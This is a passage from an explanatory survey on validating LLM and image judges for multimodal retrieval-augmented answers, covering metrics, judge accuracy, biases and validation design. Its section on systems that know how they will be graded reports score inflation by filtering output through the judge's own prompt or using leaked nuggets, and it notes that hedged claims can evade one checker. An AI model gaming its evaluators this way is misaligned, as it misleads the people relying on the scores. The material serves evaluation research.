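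The sources support three of the four claims, so InfoP is 0.75. The answer cites the wrong video for the wings, so CiteP is 2/4, or 0.5. Suppose the reference lists five claims: the two folds, the 2 cm measurement, pressing each crease firmly and throwing the plane gently. The answer contains three of these, so InfoR is 0.6. Only the two folds have a correct citation, so CiteR is 2/5, or 0.4. InfoF1 is about 0.67 and CiteF1 about 0.44.

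Instead of a yes or no, the judge can also give a score s between 0 and 1. In practice, it checks each claim c against one source d at a time, and the claim keeps its highest score:

InfoP = average over all answer claims c of [the highest s(c, d) among the sources d]

Checking a claim against each video separately avoids putting many videos in one prompt, but every extra video gives the judge another chance to accept an unsupported claim. If the judge wrongly accepts such a claim 10% of the time for each video, and these errors are independent, it will accept the claim for at least one of ten videos about 65% of the time.

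InfoP and CiteP each have two versions. The collection version checks claims against the sources themselves. The reference version checks them against text used in place of the sources, such as a human-written article. The reference version takes less compute, but it rejects a correct claim if the text doesn't mention it.

### Adapting ALCE, ARGUE and Ragas to video

Martin and colleagues compared MiRAGE with three existing sets of metrics for text, which they adapted to video.

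ALCE, which Gao and colleagues published in 2023, measures how many of the claims in a reference answer also appear in the system's answer. This compares text with text, so it needed no change for video. ALCE also checks whether all the sources cited in a sentence together support it, and whether they would still support it if one were removed. With video sources, the judge has to be given several videos at once. Martin and colleagues first sampled one frame per second, then halved the rate until the videos fitted in memory.

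ARGUE, which Mayfield and colleagues introduced in 2024 for long reports, measures how many nugget questions a report answers and how many of its sentences are supported by their citations. To adapt it to video, Martin and colleagues had a language model turn their reference claims into questions, and they checked sentences against videos instead of text documents.

ALCE and ARGUE both judge whole sentences, so a sentence with three correct facts can fail because of one unsupported detail. The second sentence about the paper aeroplane would fail because of the paper clip even if its citation for the wings were correct.

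Ragas faithfulness already splits answers into claims. To apply it to video, Martin and colleagues used the same splitting method and judge as for MiRAGE, and checked claims against one video at a time. Because Ragas measures faithfulness to the context, they checked claims only against the videos the system had used to write its answer, whereas MiRAGE checked them against all the relevant videos.

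Ragas answer relevance needed no change because it compares only questions. Context relevance was harder to adapt because it uses the total number of sentences in the context. Martin and colleagues replaced that total with a detailed summary of each video, written by a model. The model often labeled a video as having insufficient information, even when people had found relevant claims in it.

### What the video test found

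The main test used WikiVideo, a collection of articles about events and the videos that support them. Three versions of a system each wrote an article on each of ten topics. The first used no videos and added citations afterwards, the second received all the relevant videos, and the third retrieved five videos itself.

Five annotators watched the relevant videos and marked whether the videos supported each claim in the articles, which the study calls a grounding judgement. Three others scored each article's overall quality from 1 to 5. The table shows Kendall's tau between each metric and each kind of human judgement. Martin and colleagues multiply tau by 100, so 0.73 here appears as 73.3 in their paper.

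| | Grounding in the videos | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| InfoP, checked against the relevant videos | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| CiteP, checked against the cited videos | 0.27 | −0.10 |
| InfoP, checked against a written reference | −0.07 | 0.39 |
| InfoR | −0.13 | 0.67 |
| Ragas faithfulness | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| ALCE citation quality | −0.09 | −0.01 |
| ARGUE sentence support | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| ROUGE-L | −0.12 | 0.56 |
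| BERTScore | 0.00 | 0.69 |

Only InfoP using the actual videos matched the grounding judgements well. BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in the answer and a reference, best predicted overall quality but was unrelated to grounding.

Even the human grounding judgements correlated only weakly with overall quality ratings, with an average tau of 0.12. One likely reason is that annotators rating quality were asked to judge accuracy and completeness against a reference article, not the videos. A claim supported by a video could therefore earn no credit because the article left it out. Overall ratings like these may be the wrong standard for validating a faithfulness metric.

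These figures are based on very little data. According to the paper's appendix, tau compares the rankings of only three system versions. A single ranking of three versions without ties can't have a tau of 0.73, so this figure must be an average, presumably over the ten topics. If so, InfoP put 26 of 30 pairs of versions in the same order as people did and reversed four.

A metric that ordered the three versions at random on every topic would usually get an average tau between about −0.4 and 0.4. InfoP's 0.73 is well outside this range, so it probably isn't luck. The 0.03 for Ragas and the 0.12 between the two human judgements are inside it, so the study doesn't rule out a moderate relationship in either case.

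The results also call for caution because Martin and colleagues were testing their own metric. Their five annotators divided the grounding work instead of all grading the same claims, so there is no measure of human agreement to compare the metric with. One of the three versions never used videos, which may have made them easier to rank than three similar systems.

A second video dataset, WikiVideo-25, gave much weaker results. It consists of submissions to a shared task whose organisers collected only overall quality ratings. InfoP checked against the videos had an average tau of 0.05 with these ratings, and CiteP had −0.33. The comparable figure for InfoP on WikiVideo is the 0.21 for overall quality, not the 0.73 for grounding. The second dataset therefore neither contradicts nor confirms the main result.

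### Whether the metric or the judge is at fault

Ragas faithfulness and InfoP used the same judge and split answers the same way, yet one had a tau of 0.03 with human grounding judgements and the other 0.73. The main difference was which videos the judge checked, so the judge's perception can't explain the gap by itself.

Suppose an article written without videos correctly says that a storm hit on a Tuesday, and one of the relevant videos confirms this. InfoP and the annotators would count the claim as supported. Ragas is meant to check claims against the context a system was given, but this system had none. A low tau in such a case shows that being faithful to the context is different from being supported by the whole collection. A fairer test of Ragas would have people judge the claims against only the videos that each system used.

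On text, the Ragas method can still agree well with people when it uses a newer judge. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to score Ragas faithfulness on 50 answers and compared the results with two annotators' scores. The Pearson correlation was 0.83, compared with 0.96 between the annotators. These figures measure agreement on single answers, so they aren't directly comparable with tau for systems.

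But the results also depend on the judge. When Martin and colleagues replaced their Qwen3.5 judge with CLUE, a smaller model that accepts text, audio and video, InfoP's tau with the grounding judgements fell from 0.73 to 0.20. A tau of 0.20 would mean 18 of 30 pairs were in the right order, which could easily happen by chance. On a text dataset, the same replacement lowered tau only from 0.79 to 0.71 for citation support and from 0.78 to 0.74 for coverage.

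They also tested several judges on single claims. The table shows how often some of these judges were right, in per cent.

| | Text | Audio | Video | Audio and video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 73.3 | – | 79.6 | – |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 60.1 | – | 76.3 | – |
| CLUE 3B | 63.9 | 89.8 | 74.6 | 70.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 65.3 | 81.9 | 50.5 | 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 64.0 | – | 22.1 | – |

These results don't show that video is easier than text for Qwen3.5, because the claims came from different datasets and some of the text claims were labelled by GPT-4o-mini rather than by people. *Format Matters* provides better evidence about the effect of format because it kept the claims and data the same.

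Readers can still use the video column to compare judges. Half of the video claims were unsupported, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, and Qwen2.5-Omni did no better. Qwen2.5-VL's 22.1% is so far below guessing that something else probably went wrong, such as answers in an unusable format. The judges saw only one frame every two seconds, with at most 256 × 256 pixels per frame, so small on-screen text was probably often unreadable.

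Even 80% accuracy isn't enough for finding individual errors. If 90 of an article's 100 claims are supported, a judge that is right 80% of the time on both supported and unsupported claims will flag 18 supported claims and eight unsupported ones, so about seven in ten of its warnings will be false.

Martin and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap between automatic and human scores to the judge's perception. They note that when people did the checking for InfoF1, the scores correlated with overall quality at an average tau of 0.66. But those people compared each article with a reference article and didn't have to interpret any video. The result therefore supports the metric's design for comparing texts, but doesn't show how well the metric would work on video with a perfect judge.

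### Checkers for photographs and scanned pages

Ragas and MiRAGE use general-purpose models as judges. *RAG-Check* (Mortaheb, Khojastepour and colleagues, 2025) trains two specialised models instead. One scores how relevant a retrieved image is to the question. The other scores whether a statement from the answer is correct, given all the retrieved images. Each training example for both models contains a photo, a true statement about it and a false one.

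On test data, the relevance model was right 86.5% of the time and the correctness model 87.5%, about 14 percentage points better than the models they were built from. The correctness model accepted 94.0% of correct statements but rejected only 80.6% of incorrect ones.

Mortaheb and colleagues then tested the correctness model on a working system's answers to 1,000 questions, with five retrieved images each. Its judgments matched a human evaluator's on 91% of statements. This result looks stronger than many high agreement figures because wrong statements were probably common. By the model's own estimate, most of the systems tested were right about 60% to 68% of the time. If the evaluator also judged about 65% of the statements correct, 91% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.8.

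But all the images were everyday photographs, such as people eating pizza. Recognising a pizza is very different from reading a value off a chart or a clause in a scanned contract. The checker also skips statements it classifies as subjective, based on a list of signs that includes "might", "often" and "many". A system could therefore avoid some checks by hedging its claims.

*Journey Before Destination* (2025) checks a model's reasoning about images instead of its final answer. Two annotators read 300 chains of reasoning and marked which steps described something in the image and which of those were wrong. On average, a chain had 5.7 steps, of which a little over three described the image and 0.6 were wrong about it. Marking these steps separately helps to distinguish a misread image from a faulty inference.

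MM-RAGChecker, the claim checker in *MRAG-Suite*, covers charts, slides, scanned forms and pages from scientific papers. It checks each claim separately against up to three images and three passages, without first turning the images into captions. For each one, the judge decides whether it supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. The claim counts as supported if any item supports it, contradicted if none supports it but at least one contradicts it, and neutral otherwise:

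faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

hallucination rate = neutral claims / all claims

Contradicted claims lower faithfulness but don't count as hallucinations. Because of the order of the rules, one mistaken "support" also overrides any number of correct contradictions. A claim that a wing fold is 2 cm passes if the judge misreads one diagram as showing 2 cm, even if the text and both other diagrams give 3 cm.

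*MRAG-Suite* doesn't compare the checker's verdicts with human ones. Its annotators' kappa of 0.74 measures their agreement on whether questions were ambiguous. By the paper's definitions, faithfulness and the hallucination rate shouldn't add up to more than 100%, but they are 39.5% and 85.1% for Claude 3.5 on one set of photographs, and 50.1% and 60.9% for another model on technical plots. The design is a sensible way to extend claim checking to images, but these numbers aren't reliable evidence of how faithful any system is.

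### Checking the image or a written description

An evaluator can have a model describe the images and give the judge those descriptions instead. The judge then compares text with text, which costs less and is closer to how researchers have mostly tested judges. But the judge may reject correct claims that the description leaves out and accept incorrect ones that repeat its mistakes. A judge given the image itself can avoid both errors, but only if it reads the image correctly.

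On WikiVideo, InfoP had a tau of 0.73 with human grounding judgements when the judge checked claims against the videos, but −0.07 when it checked them against a written reference. This gap somewhat exaggerates how much text leaves out, because people wrote the reference to summarise a topic, not to describe everything in the videos.

In *Comparison of Text-Based and Image-Based Retrieval in Modern Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Lumer, Cardenas and colleagues (2025) found that searching images of a company's earnings slides retrieved the right slides better than searching GPT-5's descriptions of them, which included the slides' labels and numbers. Image search scored 13 percentage points higher on a standard measure of ranking quality. The two methods also used different embedding models, so the descriptions may not account for the whole difference. The test had only 40 questions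 and measured retrieval and answering, not judging.

*Format Matters* points in the opposite direction, since models did much better with a table written as text than with a chart of the same numbers. A complete and accurate transcript may therefore be better for a judge than the image, but producing one is difficult. For *SciClaimEval*, Ho and colleagues had GPT-5-nano convert tables into a structured text format. Of the 100 conversions they checked, 19 had major errors and 22 had minor ones, even though the model had worked from the tables' source code rather than from images.

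Having the judge describe a chart before giving its verdict doesn't reliably help. When Kumar and colleagues tried this with basic bar charts, macro-F1 fell by 13.5 points for Qwen2.5-VL 7B and 3.3 points for the 32B version, but rose by 4.6 points for InternVL3 8B. They suggest that the Qwen models attended little to the chart and so described it unreliably.

Descriptions can still be competitive. In the NTCIR-19 task, the team VerifyAI turned images into text and passed the text to a separate judge. It got 72.2% of pairs right, while the best team that judged items separately got 73.8%. Another team, SciNex, built one version of its system that gave the judge both the images and descriptions written without knowledge of the claim. SciNex's best run got 57.4%. Ho and colleagues also found that teams did no better overall with tables in text formats than with images of tables, though few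 teams tried the text formats. Because the teams used different models and methods, these results don't show which kind of input is better.

A good comparison would need claims that depend on the image itself. *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG* (2026) notes that some questions meant to require an image can be answered from its caption or the surrounding text, so it checks what text the retriever can find and separates these questions from "pixel-only" ones. A test of faithfulness judges could do the same. Otherwise, a judge that reads only captions might appear to understand images.

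For short factual questions, a judge may not need the image or a description of it, because it can compare the answer with a reference answer. In *BayesRAG* (2026), Qwen3 32B used this method to grade answers about long documents containing charts and images, and it agreed with experts on 98% of 200 answers. Most of the reference answers were numbers or names, which made the comparison easy.

*Navigating Sparse Evidence* (2026) also argues that judging is reliable when the expected answer is a year, an institution or a value. In its test, two language models graded the same answers about slides and gave the system overall scores of 77.16 and 76.98. The score therefore depended little on the choice of judge, but this doesn't show that either judge agreed with people.

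These results don't carry over to long explanations. The grading prompt that Jo and colleagues used requires extra claims to be accurate according to the reference answer, so a judge may reject correct details that the reference leaves out.

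## Systematic errors of text judges and image judges

A judge's random mistakes mostly cancel out over many answers, but high average agreement can hide mistakes that all go in the same direction. Researchers have found several such biases in text judges, although one careful recent check found almost none. Image judges share some of these biases, and many have a more serious one of their own, grading mostly from the text. In one test, removing the image lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by only one percentage point.

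### Favouring a model's own family

A judge model may give higher grades to its own answers or those of closely related models, since similar training may have given these models the same criteria for a good answer.

Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources*, looked for a judge's bias toward its own model family and didn't find it. Their benchmark asks questions about the orders, reviews and customer messages of a simulated retailer. Qwen3.6-Plus graded the answers of ten models, including its own and those of two other Qwen models. Two judges from other families graded all 16,800 answers again. Qwen3.6-Plus scored the Qwen models 0.1 percentage points lower than one of these judges did and 0.8 points lower than the other. It scored its own answers 0.7 points higher than one judge did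 and 1.2 points lower than the other.

The judge's verdicts on 2,500 answers also agreed closely with human labels (kappa 0.96), and 98.4% of its verdicts stayed the same over three runs. Of the answers that a simple program could check, such as numbers and names, the judge marked 47.3% as correct and the program marked 46.8%.

These results are about as good as a judge can achieve, but the task gave stylistic preferences little chance to affect the verdict. The judge only had to decide whether an answer meant the same as a known answer, which was often a price or a name. A judge choosing between two long explanations has far more opportunity to favour a familiar style.

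For answers about images, the evidence is older and mixed. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely used model that could read images, slightly favoured its own answers, while Google's Gemini did not. They attribute GPT-4V's preference partly to its training in ethical guidelines, because it gave high scores to answers that stressed privacy. In the later test by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4o also overrated answers it had helped produce. The bias can therefore persist when images are added, but none of these tests shows whether images make it stronger.

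### Leniency

Judges often pass answers they should fail. Thakur and colleagues estimated the strength of this tendency in a study of trivia answers. They assumed that a judge gives the right verdict a certain share of the time and otherwise guesses, then estimated that share and how often the judge guesses "correct". For GPT-4 Turbo, the estimates were 87% and 69%, so it would pass about 9% of wrong answers (0.13 × 0.69) and fail about 4% of right ones. For Llama 2 70B, they were 66% and 99%, so it would pass about a third of wrong answers.

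Judges had the most trouble with vague answers. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98.3% of answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of incomplete answers, such as "Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" for "Edward VI, Mary I and Elizabeth I". Some judges also accepted nonsense. For example, Llama 2 70B passed a significant number of answers that consisted only of "Yes" or "Sure". Thakur and colleagues suspect that when an answer is unrelated to the question, the judge may grade one of the reference answers in the prompt instead.

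Leniency varies with the task as well as the model. GPT-4o judged citations too leniently at TREC 2024 but judged nuggets more strictly than people did.

Image judges can be lenient too. When Chen and colleagues asked Gemini for scores from 1 to 5, it gave mostly 4s and seldom a 1 or 2. They suggest that its training data contained too few negative verdicts. Leniency may matter more for images, because a judge that can't make out a detail may accept what the answer says about it.

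### Order, length and prompt wording

Some judges favour whichever answer comes first or last, as Norman and colleagues found for two recent text models. Image judges do this too, at least weak ones. Chen and colleagues asked LLaVA, an open model, to rank several answers. When the prompt contained the sequence "ABCD" as an example, LLaVA copied that order in 88.2% of its responses. Giving it several examples reduced the problem.

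Thakur and colleagues found that when a trivia question had several acceptable answers, most small judges were sensitive to the order in which the prompt listed them, while large judges were much less sensitive.

Judges also tend to prefer longer answers. Chen and colleagues measured this for answers about images by lengthening the answers without changing their meaning. The average score rose by 0.6 points out of 5 with GPT-4V and by 0.75 with Gemini. The problem persists. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) tests image judges on ten skills, including resisting length bias and spotting errors in a chain of reasoning, and reports systematic weaknesses in existing judges.

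Prompt wording seems to matter less for strong text judges than for weak ones. Thakur and colleagues tried four prompts, from 45 tokens with no guidelines to 301 tokens with guidelines and examples. The three best judges' agreement with people rose only slightly with more guidance. Weaker judges did worse with longer prompts, perhaps because they couldn't follow so many instructions at once.

Changing the prompt had a large effect on even the best image judge of its time, GPT-4V. Chen and colleagues asked it to reason about the picture and the question in three extra steps before judging. On ten datasets, the correlation between its scores and human scores fell from 0.56 to 0.30. Its accuracy at choosing between two answers fell from 81% to 73%, and Gemini's fell from 72% to 38%. The extra steps gave the judge more chances to misread the picture and base its verdict on the mistake.

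### Systems that know how they will be graded

A developer who knows how the judge works can raise a system's score without improving its answers much. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because developers tune their systems to the scores they see and judges' prompts are often public.

In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system called Crucible to measure how much such knowledge helps. Crucible writes its own list of nuggets from the retrieved documents, finds sentences that cover them and combines these into a report with citations. The judge was an automatic version of ARGUE. The test used 19 report requests, with nuggets that people had written without help from a language model.

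In one experiment, Crucible ran the judge's own citation prompt on every sentence and removed those that failed, and its citation score rose by 18–20%. In another, Crucible received the official nuggets instead of writing its own, and its nugget coverage rose by 44–59%. With both advantages, it scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on all four measures.

Receiving the exact nuggets is an extreme case, but systems can partly predict them. For a request about weedkiller lawsuits, Crucible independently generated one of the official questions, about how much a court had ordered the manufacturer to pay a particular man. Predicting the official nuggets should be even easier when a language model writes them.

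Dietz and colleagues don't believe the near-perfect scores reflect real quality, but some of the improvement may be genuine. They read one ordinary report and one that used both advantages, and couldn't agree on which had more relevant facts, though one of them found the citations in the second report more faithful.

Results from TREC 2025 suggest that an automatic judge's scores can become misleading when a system filters its citations with the judge's own prompt. In one task with an automatic judge, this filtering raised one team's citation score from 0.83 to 0.99, and all of its filtered submissions scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In another task, where people checked the citations, the team's methods scored between 0.59 and 0.80. The tasks differed, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the automatic scores no longer separated methods that may have differed a great deal.

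This kind of tuning can also undo an earlier validation. Dietz and colleagues cite an experiment with UMBRELA, an open-source judge of retrieved passages. Its ranking of 60 systems originally had a tau of 0.89 with the human ranking. When researchers used UMBRELA's own labels to reorder the systems' search results, tau fell to 0.63, and to 0.38 for the top ten. People agreed that the reordering had improved the results, but UMBRELA's scores were now biased, especially for the best systems. High agreement with people therefore holds only for the kind of system tested, and developers may soon build a different kind.

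Dietz and colleagues tested only text, but Ma and colleagues used the same image metrics to select training data and to grade the trained models, which creates a similar risk. The risk would be greater with a judge that rewards confident visual detail without checking it, because a system could then raise its score by describing things that aren't in the picture.

### The first large benchmark of image judges

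*MLLM-as-a-Judge* (MLLM stands for "multimodal large language model") was the first large study of how well models grade answers about images. Chen and colleagues collected answers to questions about photographs, charts, mathematical diagrams and other pictures. Six of the researchers graded the answers, and so did 11 models.

GPT-4V was the best judge, agreeing with people on 77% of pairs when ties were left out and 64% when a tie was an option. Its scores for single answers correlated with human scores at 0.49. When it ranked a batch of answers, its order differed from the human one by an average of 0.36, on a scale where 0 means identical. Chen and colleagues concluded that models were good at choosing between two answers but poor at scoring and ranking.

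The contrast between the correlation of 0.49 and the 77% figure is smaller than it looks. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.49 means putting about 66% of random pairs in the right order, and the 77% excludes the hard cases that people called ties. But GPT-4V was also less consistent at the harder tasks. Over six runs, it gave the same verdict more than half the time for 67.5% of pairs, 61.1% of scores and 41.8% of rankings.

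Chen and colleagues removed the images for a tenth of the data. GPT-4V still agreed with people on 86.8% of pairs, excluding ties, and on 87.8% when it received a written description of the picture instead. Both figures are higher than its usual 77%, although they come from a different and much smaller sample. They took this as a sign that text models could judge such answers if given good descriptions. The results also suggest that, for many pairs, a judge can predict which answer people will prefer without seeing the picture.

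Visual information mattered more for scoring. GPT-4V's correlation with human scores was 0.30 without any visual information and 0.44 with a description of the image. But descriptions lowered the correlation for three weaker text models, including GPT-3.5.

### Taking the picture away

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) repeated this test with newer judges. Each judge chose between two answers to a question about an image, first with the image and then without it. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which the judges agreed with people, for pairs from *MLLM-as-a-Judge* and from VL-RewardBench, a harder benchmark.

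| | *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, with image | Without image | VL-RewardBench, with image | Without image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 | 65.5 | 61.1 | 57.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9 | 64.9 | 56.3 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 65.3 | 62.5 | 59.5 | 55.4 |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 59.0 | 60.0 | 48.8 | 46.3 |

The image never added more than about four points, and LLaVA did slightly better without it on the first benchmark. A judge can therefore get a respectable score on these tests without using the image. *MJ1* (2026), which trains a judge to check images more carefully, uses the term "visual grounding failure" for a judge that does better than chance while ignoring the image.

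Zou and colleagues argue that the judges rate answers by how informative they look. In one example, the judge compared two answers to a question about the name of a park in a photo of a bench. The first correctly said that the photo doesn't show the name. The second gave a name and claimed that it was inscribed on the bench. People chose the first answer and the judge chose the second, although the same model, when asked the question directly, correctly replied that it couldn't tell the name.

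To measure this bias, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o read each pair of answers without the image and pick the more informative one. They then compared each judge's accuracy on pairs where people preferred that answer with its accuracy on pairs where people preferred the other one. On the pairs from *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, the gap was 59 points for GPT-4o, 53 for Llama 3.2 Vision and 41 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

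The less informative answer was better in only 32% of these pairs. GPT-4o's overall accuracy was 66%, but the published figures imply that it was right about 85% of the time when the more informative answer was better and only about 26% of the time when it was worse. When Zou and colleagues balanced the two kinds of pairs, the judges' accuracy fell to around 55%, not much better than chance.

Length explains only part of the bias. After Zou and colleagues made the two answers equally long, the gap was still 45 points for GPT-4o and 34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judges were somewhat less biased when they could see the image.

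The exact size of the gap is uncertain. GPT-4o labeled which answers were informative, so the figure for GPT-4o as a judge is probably inflated, though models from other companies also show large gaps. People may also sometimes have preferred the plainer answer because the other rambled, not because it was wrong.

Zou and colleagues propose having the judge first use the image to correct both answers, then compare each answer with the corrected version. This reduced the bias by up to 17% and raised accuracy by up to 9.8%. It probably helps because the last step compares only texts.

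### Swapped pictures

Removing the image is a weak test if judges can usually pick the better answer from the text alone. Lee, Park and Im (2026) used a more direct test in *MM-JudgeBias*. They had 26 models score single answers from 1 to 10, then changed part of the input and had the models score the same answers again. If a bar chart replaces a photo of a dog, an answer about the dog should lose nearly all its points.

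Their measure is the share of the possible points that the judge takes off:

sensitivity = (original score − new score) / (original score − 1)

Sensitivity is 0 if the score goes up. A judge that lowers a score from 9 to 5 has a sensitivity of 4/8, or 0.5. The table shows average results for some of the judges, all using extended reasoning except GPT-4.1 mini.

| | Image blacked out | Unrelated image | Unrelated question | Image blacked out and no question |
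|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| o3 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.14 |

Every judge lowered its score when the question didn't match the answer, but many barely did so when the picture didn't match. If an answer originally scored 9 out of 10, GPT-5.1 would typically still give it between 6 and 7 with a completely unrelated picture, while Gemini 3 Pro would give it between 1 and 2.

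A judge might reasonably treat a black image as a picture that failed to load, and score the answer as if it had been written for the right picture. GPT-5.1's low sensitivity when both the question and the picture were missing fits this explanation. But the explanation doesn't justify a good score for an answer about a dog when the picture shows a bar chart.

Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 all came out in late 2025 and were among the strongest models of their time, yet their sensitivity to a swapped picture ranged from 0.30 to 0.96. So a model can avoid this failure, but its general ability is a poor guide to whether it checks the picture. Newer models may do better, though their general ability is probably a poor guide too.

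The results also help to explain those of Zou and colleagues. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a sensitivity of 0.42 to a black image and 0.76 to an unrelated one, so it does respond to pictures. Yet its accuracy fell by only two or three points when it had to choose between two answers without seeing the image. A judge without the image can give both answers lower scores and still pick the more detailed one, which is usually the one people preferred.

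### Captions, text in the image and extra images

Lee and colleagues also made changes that shouldn't affect the score, and measured how stable it stayed:

stability = 1 − size of the change / largest possible change

Judges were tested after an accurate, detailed caption was added to the question, keywords from the question were written onto the image, or an unrelated image was added to a task that needed only text. Most leading judges were fairly steady. With an added caption, stability was 0.94 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.92 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.91 for GPT-5.1, which means a change of half to three-quarters of a point for an original score of 9. With keywords on the image, their stability was between 0.90 and 0.93. Some of this change is probably ordinary variation between runs. A small open model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, was less stable, at 0.74 with a caption and 0.77 with keywords.

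These changes were harmless because the captions were accurate and the keywords came from the question. A wrong picture with a convincing caption would be a harder test and is a more likely problem in answers that contain images.

An unrelated extra image also had little effect on most of the best judges. Stability was 0.96 for GPT-5.1 and 0.95 for Gemini 3 Pro. For Claude Opus 4.5 it was 0.93 with extended reasoning but 0.81 without, which would move a score of 9 by about a point and a half. The test only measures whether an extra picture distracts a judge from a text task, so a stable judge might still confuse several relevant pictures. When grading instructions for a paper aeroplane with five similar diagrams, for example, it might check the text of step two against the diagram for step three.

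### Misreading the picture or ignoring it

A judge that accepts a false claim about an image may have misread the image, or read it correctly but failed to use what it saw. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) separates these errors by pairing a correct answer with a copy in which only a visual detail is wrong. If a judge fails to mark down the copy, the researchers ask it directly about that detail. A wrong reply suggests that the judge misread the image, while a correct one suggests that the answer's plausible wording swayed it.

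Zou and colleagues report that judges often gave the right reply when asked directly but then chose the wrong answer. Similarly, Kumar and colleagues found that models picked up information from charts without using it in their verdicts. Developers might therefore be able to improve a judge's verdicts without improving its visual perception, as Zou and colleagues did by adding a correction step.

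*MJ1* suggests that judges lose track of the image partly because they pay less and less attention to it as they write a long analysis, and they give the score only at the end. *MJ1* therefore trains the judge to check the image explicitly and rewards it when its score is consistent with that check.

Judges also invent visual details. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, they did this more often when ranking a batch of answers than when scoring one or comparing two. Adding a reasoning step about the picture, the question or both reduced these errors by 28% to 49% on a set of especially hard cases. But three extra steps also reduced the judges' agreement with people.

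### High agreement without seeing the picture

A judge can agree closely with people about answers to visual questions without being given the pictures. Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Leave Unsaid*, collected 653 questions with pictures from Korean online forums, such as what a device above a car's steering wheel is for. They removed questions that a model could answer about as well without the picture. They report a correlation of 0.82 between their judge, GPT-5 mini, and human raters.

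The judge never received the pictures. Its prompt contained the question, the answer and a checklist of one to five points that a correct answer should cover, for example that the device is a camera that monitors the driver. The prompt also instructed it to use only the text of the answer. The judge therefore only had to compare the answer with the checklist, although the system being tested needed to see the picture.

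Four people rated how appropriate the judge's verdicts were on a five-point scale instead of grading the answers themselves, and it isn't clear how those ratings translate into a correlation with the judge's scores. The 250 test answers were also spread evenly from very low to very high scores, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. Where the raters disagreed with the judge, it had often matched keywords without checking the meaning or had been too lenient, two familiar faults of text judges.

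Choi, Son and colleagues also compared GPT-5 mini with three other judges and found correlations of 0.86 to 0.90. This is good evidence that the checklists are clear enough for different models to apply in the same way. But all four judges worked from text, so their agreement isn't evidence that any of them can read an image.

When Lee and colleagues replaced the picture with an unrelated one, the same model, GPT-5 mini, took off only 19% of the possible points. The prompts and tasks differed, but the two results don't contradict each other, because a model can be good at judging whether an answer matches a checklist and still be poor at judging whether it matches a picture.

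## Testing a judge for answers that mix text and images

GPT-5 mini's results show that a judge that passes one kind of test may fail another. A validation study therefore has to use the same kind of answers, inputs and grades as the evaluation it is meant to support. For answers that contain images, the study needs human grades of real answers, answers with planted errors, and a check of how the judge grades without the images.

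### What the scores are for

Researchers should start by writing down the decision the scores will inform. To choose between systems, they need to measure system-level agreement and examine the judge's errors on each system separately. To block bad answers before users see them, they need to measure item-level agreement, especially the share of bad answers the judge catches and the share of good ones it wrongly blocks.

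They should also choose the measure of agreement in advance. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues, 2025) compared six judges with human ratings of legal search systems at Bloomberg. GPT-4o gave the same rating as people 56% of the time. Its Cohen's kappa was 0.35, but its score on one version of Gwet's AC2, which is related to AC1 and gives credit for near misses, was 0.78. Someone choosing a measure after seeing these results could report either weak or strong agreement. Pradhan and colleagues recommend AC2 when most ratings are similar. But a judge that passes nearly everything can score well on such measures, so they are a poor guide to how well a judge filters answers.

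### Real answers and independent grades

The test answers should come from several working systems, including some that use many images and some that use few. A judge that catches one system's mistakes may miss another's, and deliberately spoiled answers are often too easy to spot. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends randomly selecting the answers that people grade and, when systems answer the same questions, grading the same questions for every system. Otherwise, one system might look better only because people graded its answers to easier questions.

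The paper recommends at least 30 human-graded answers per system and treats 15 as the absolute minimum. Thirty is enough for the statistical methods to work but not for a precise result. If 72% of 30 answers pass, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points.

At least three people should grade each answer, with the pictures in place and the sources open, and without seeing the judge's score. Researchers should then report how well these people agree on each quality. If people can't agree on whether a picture helps, their grades are a poor standard for testing a judge. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) found a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.12 in two sets of human preferences between generated images. The paper recommends an alpha of at least 0.2 before testing a judge. Below that, clearer instructions for the graders would probably help more than a better judge.

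Agreement between two models can't replace the human grades, because both models can miss the same errors. *Can AI Draw Science?* (2026), a benchmark for generated scientific figures, reports correlations of 0.58 to 0.63 between GPT-4o and Gemini on 46 pairs of images. It reasonably treats these as a preliminary check while expert ratings are being collected.

### Separate tests for text, images and the whole answer

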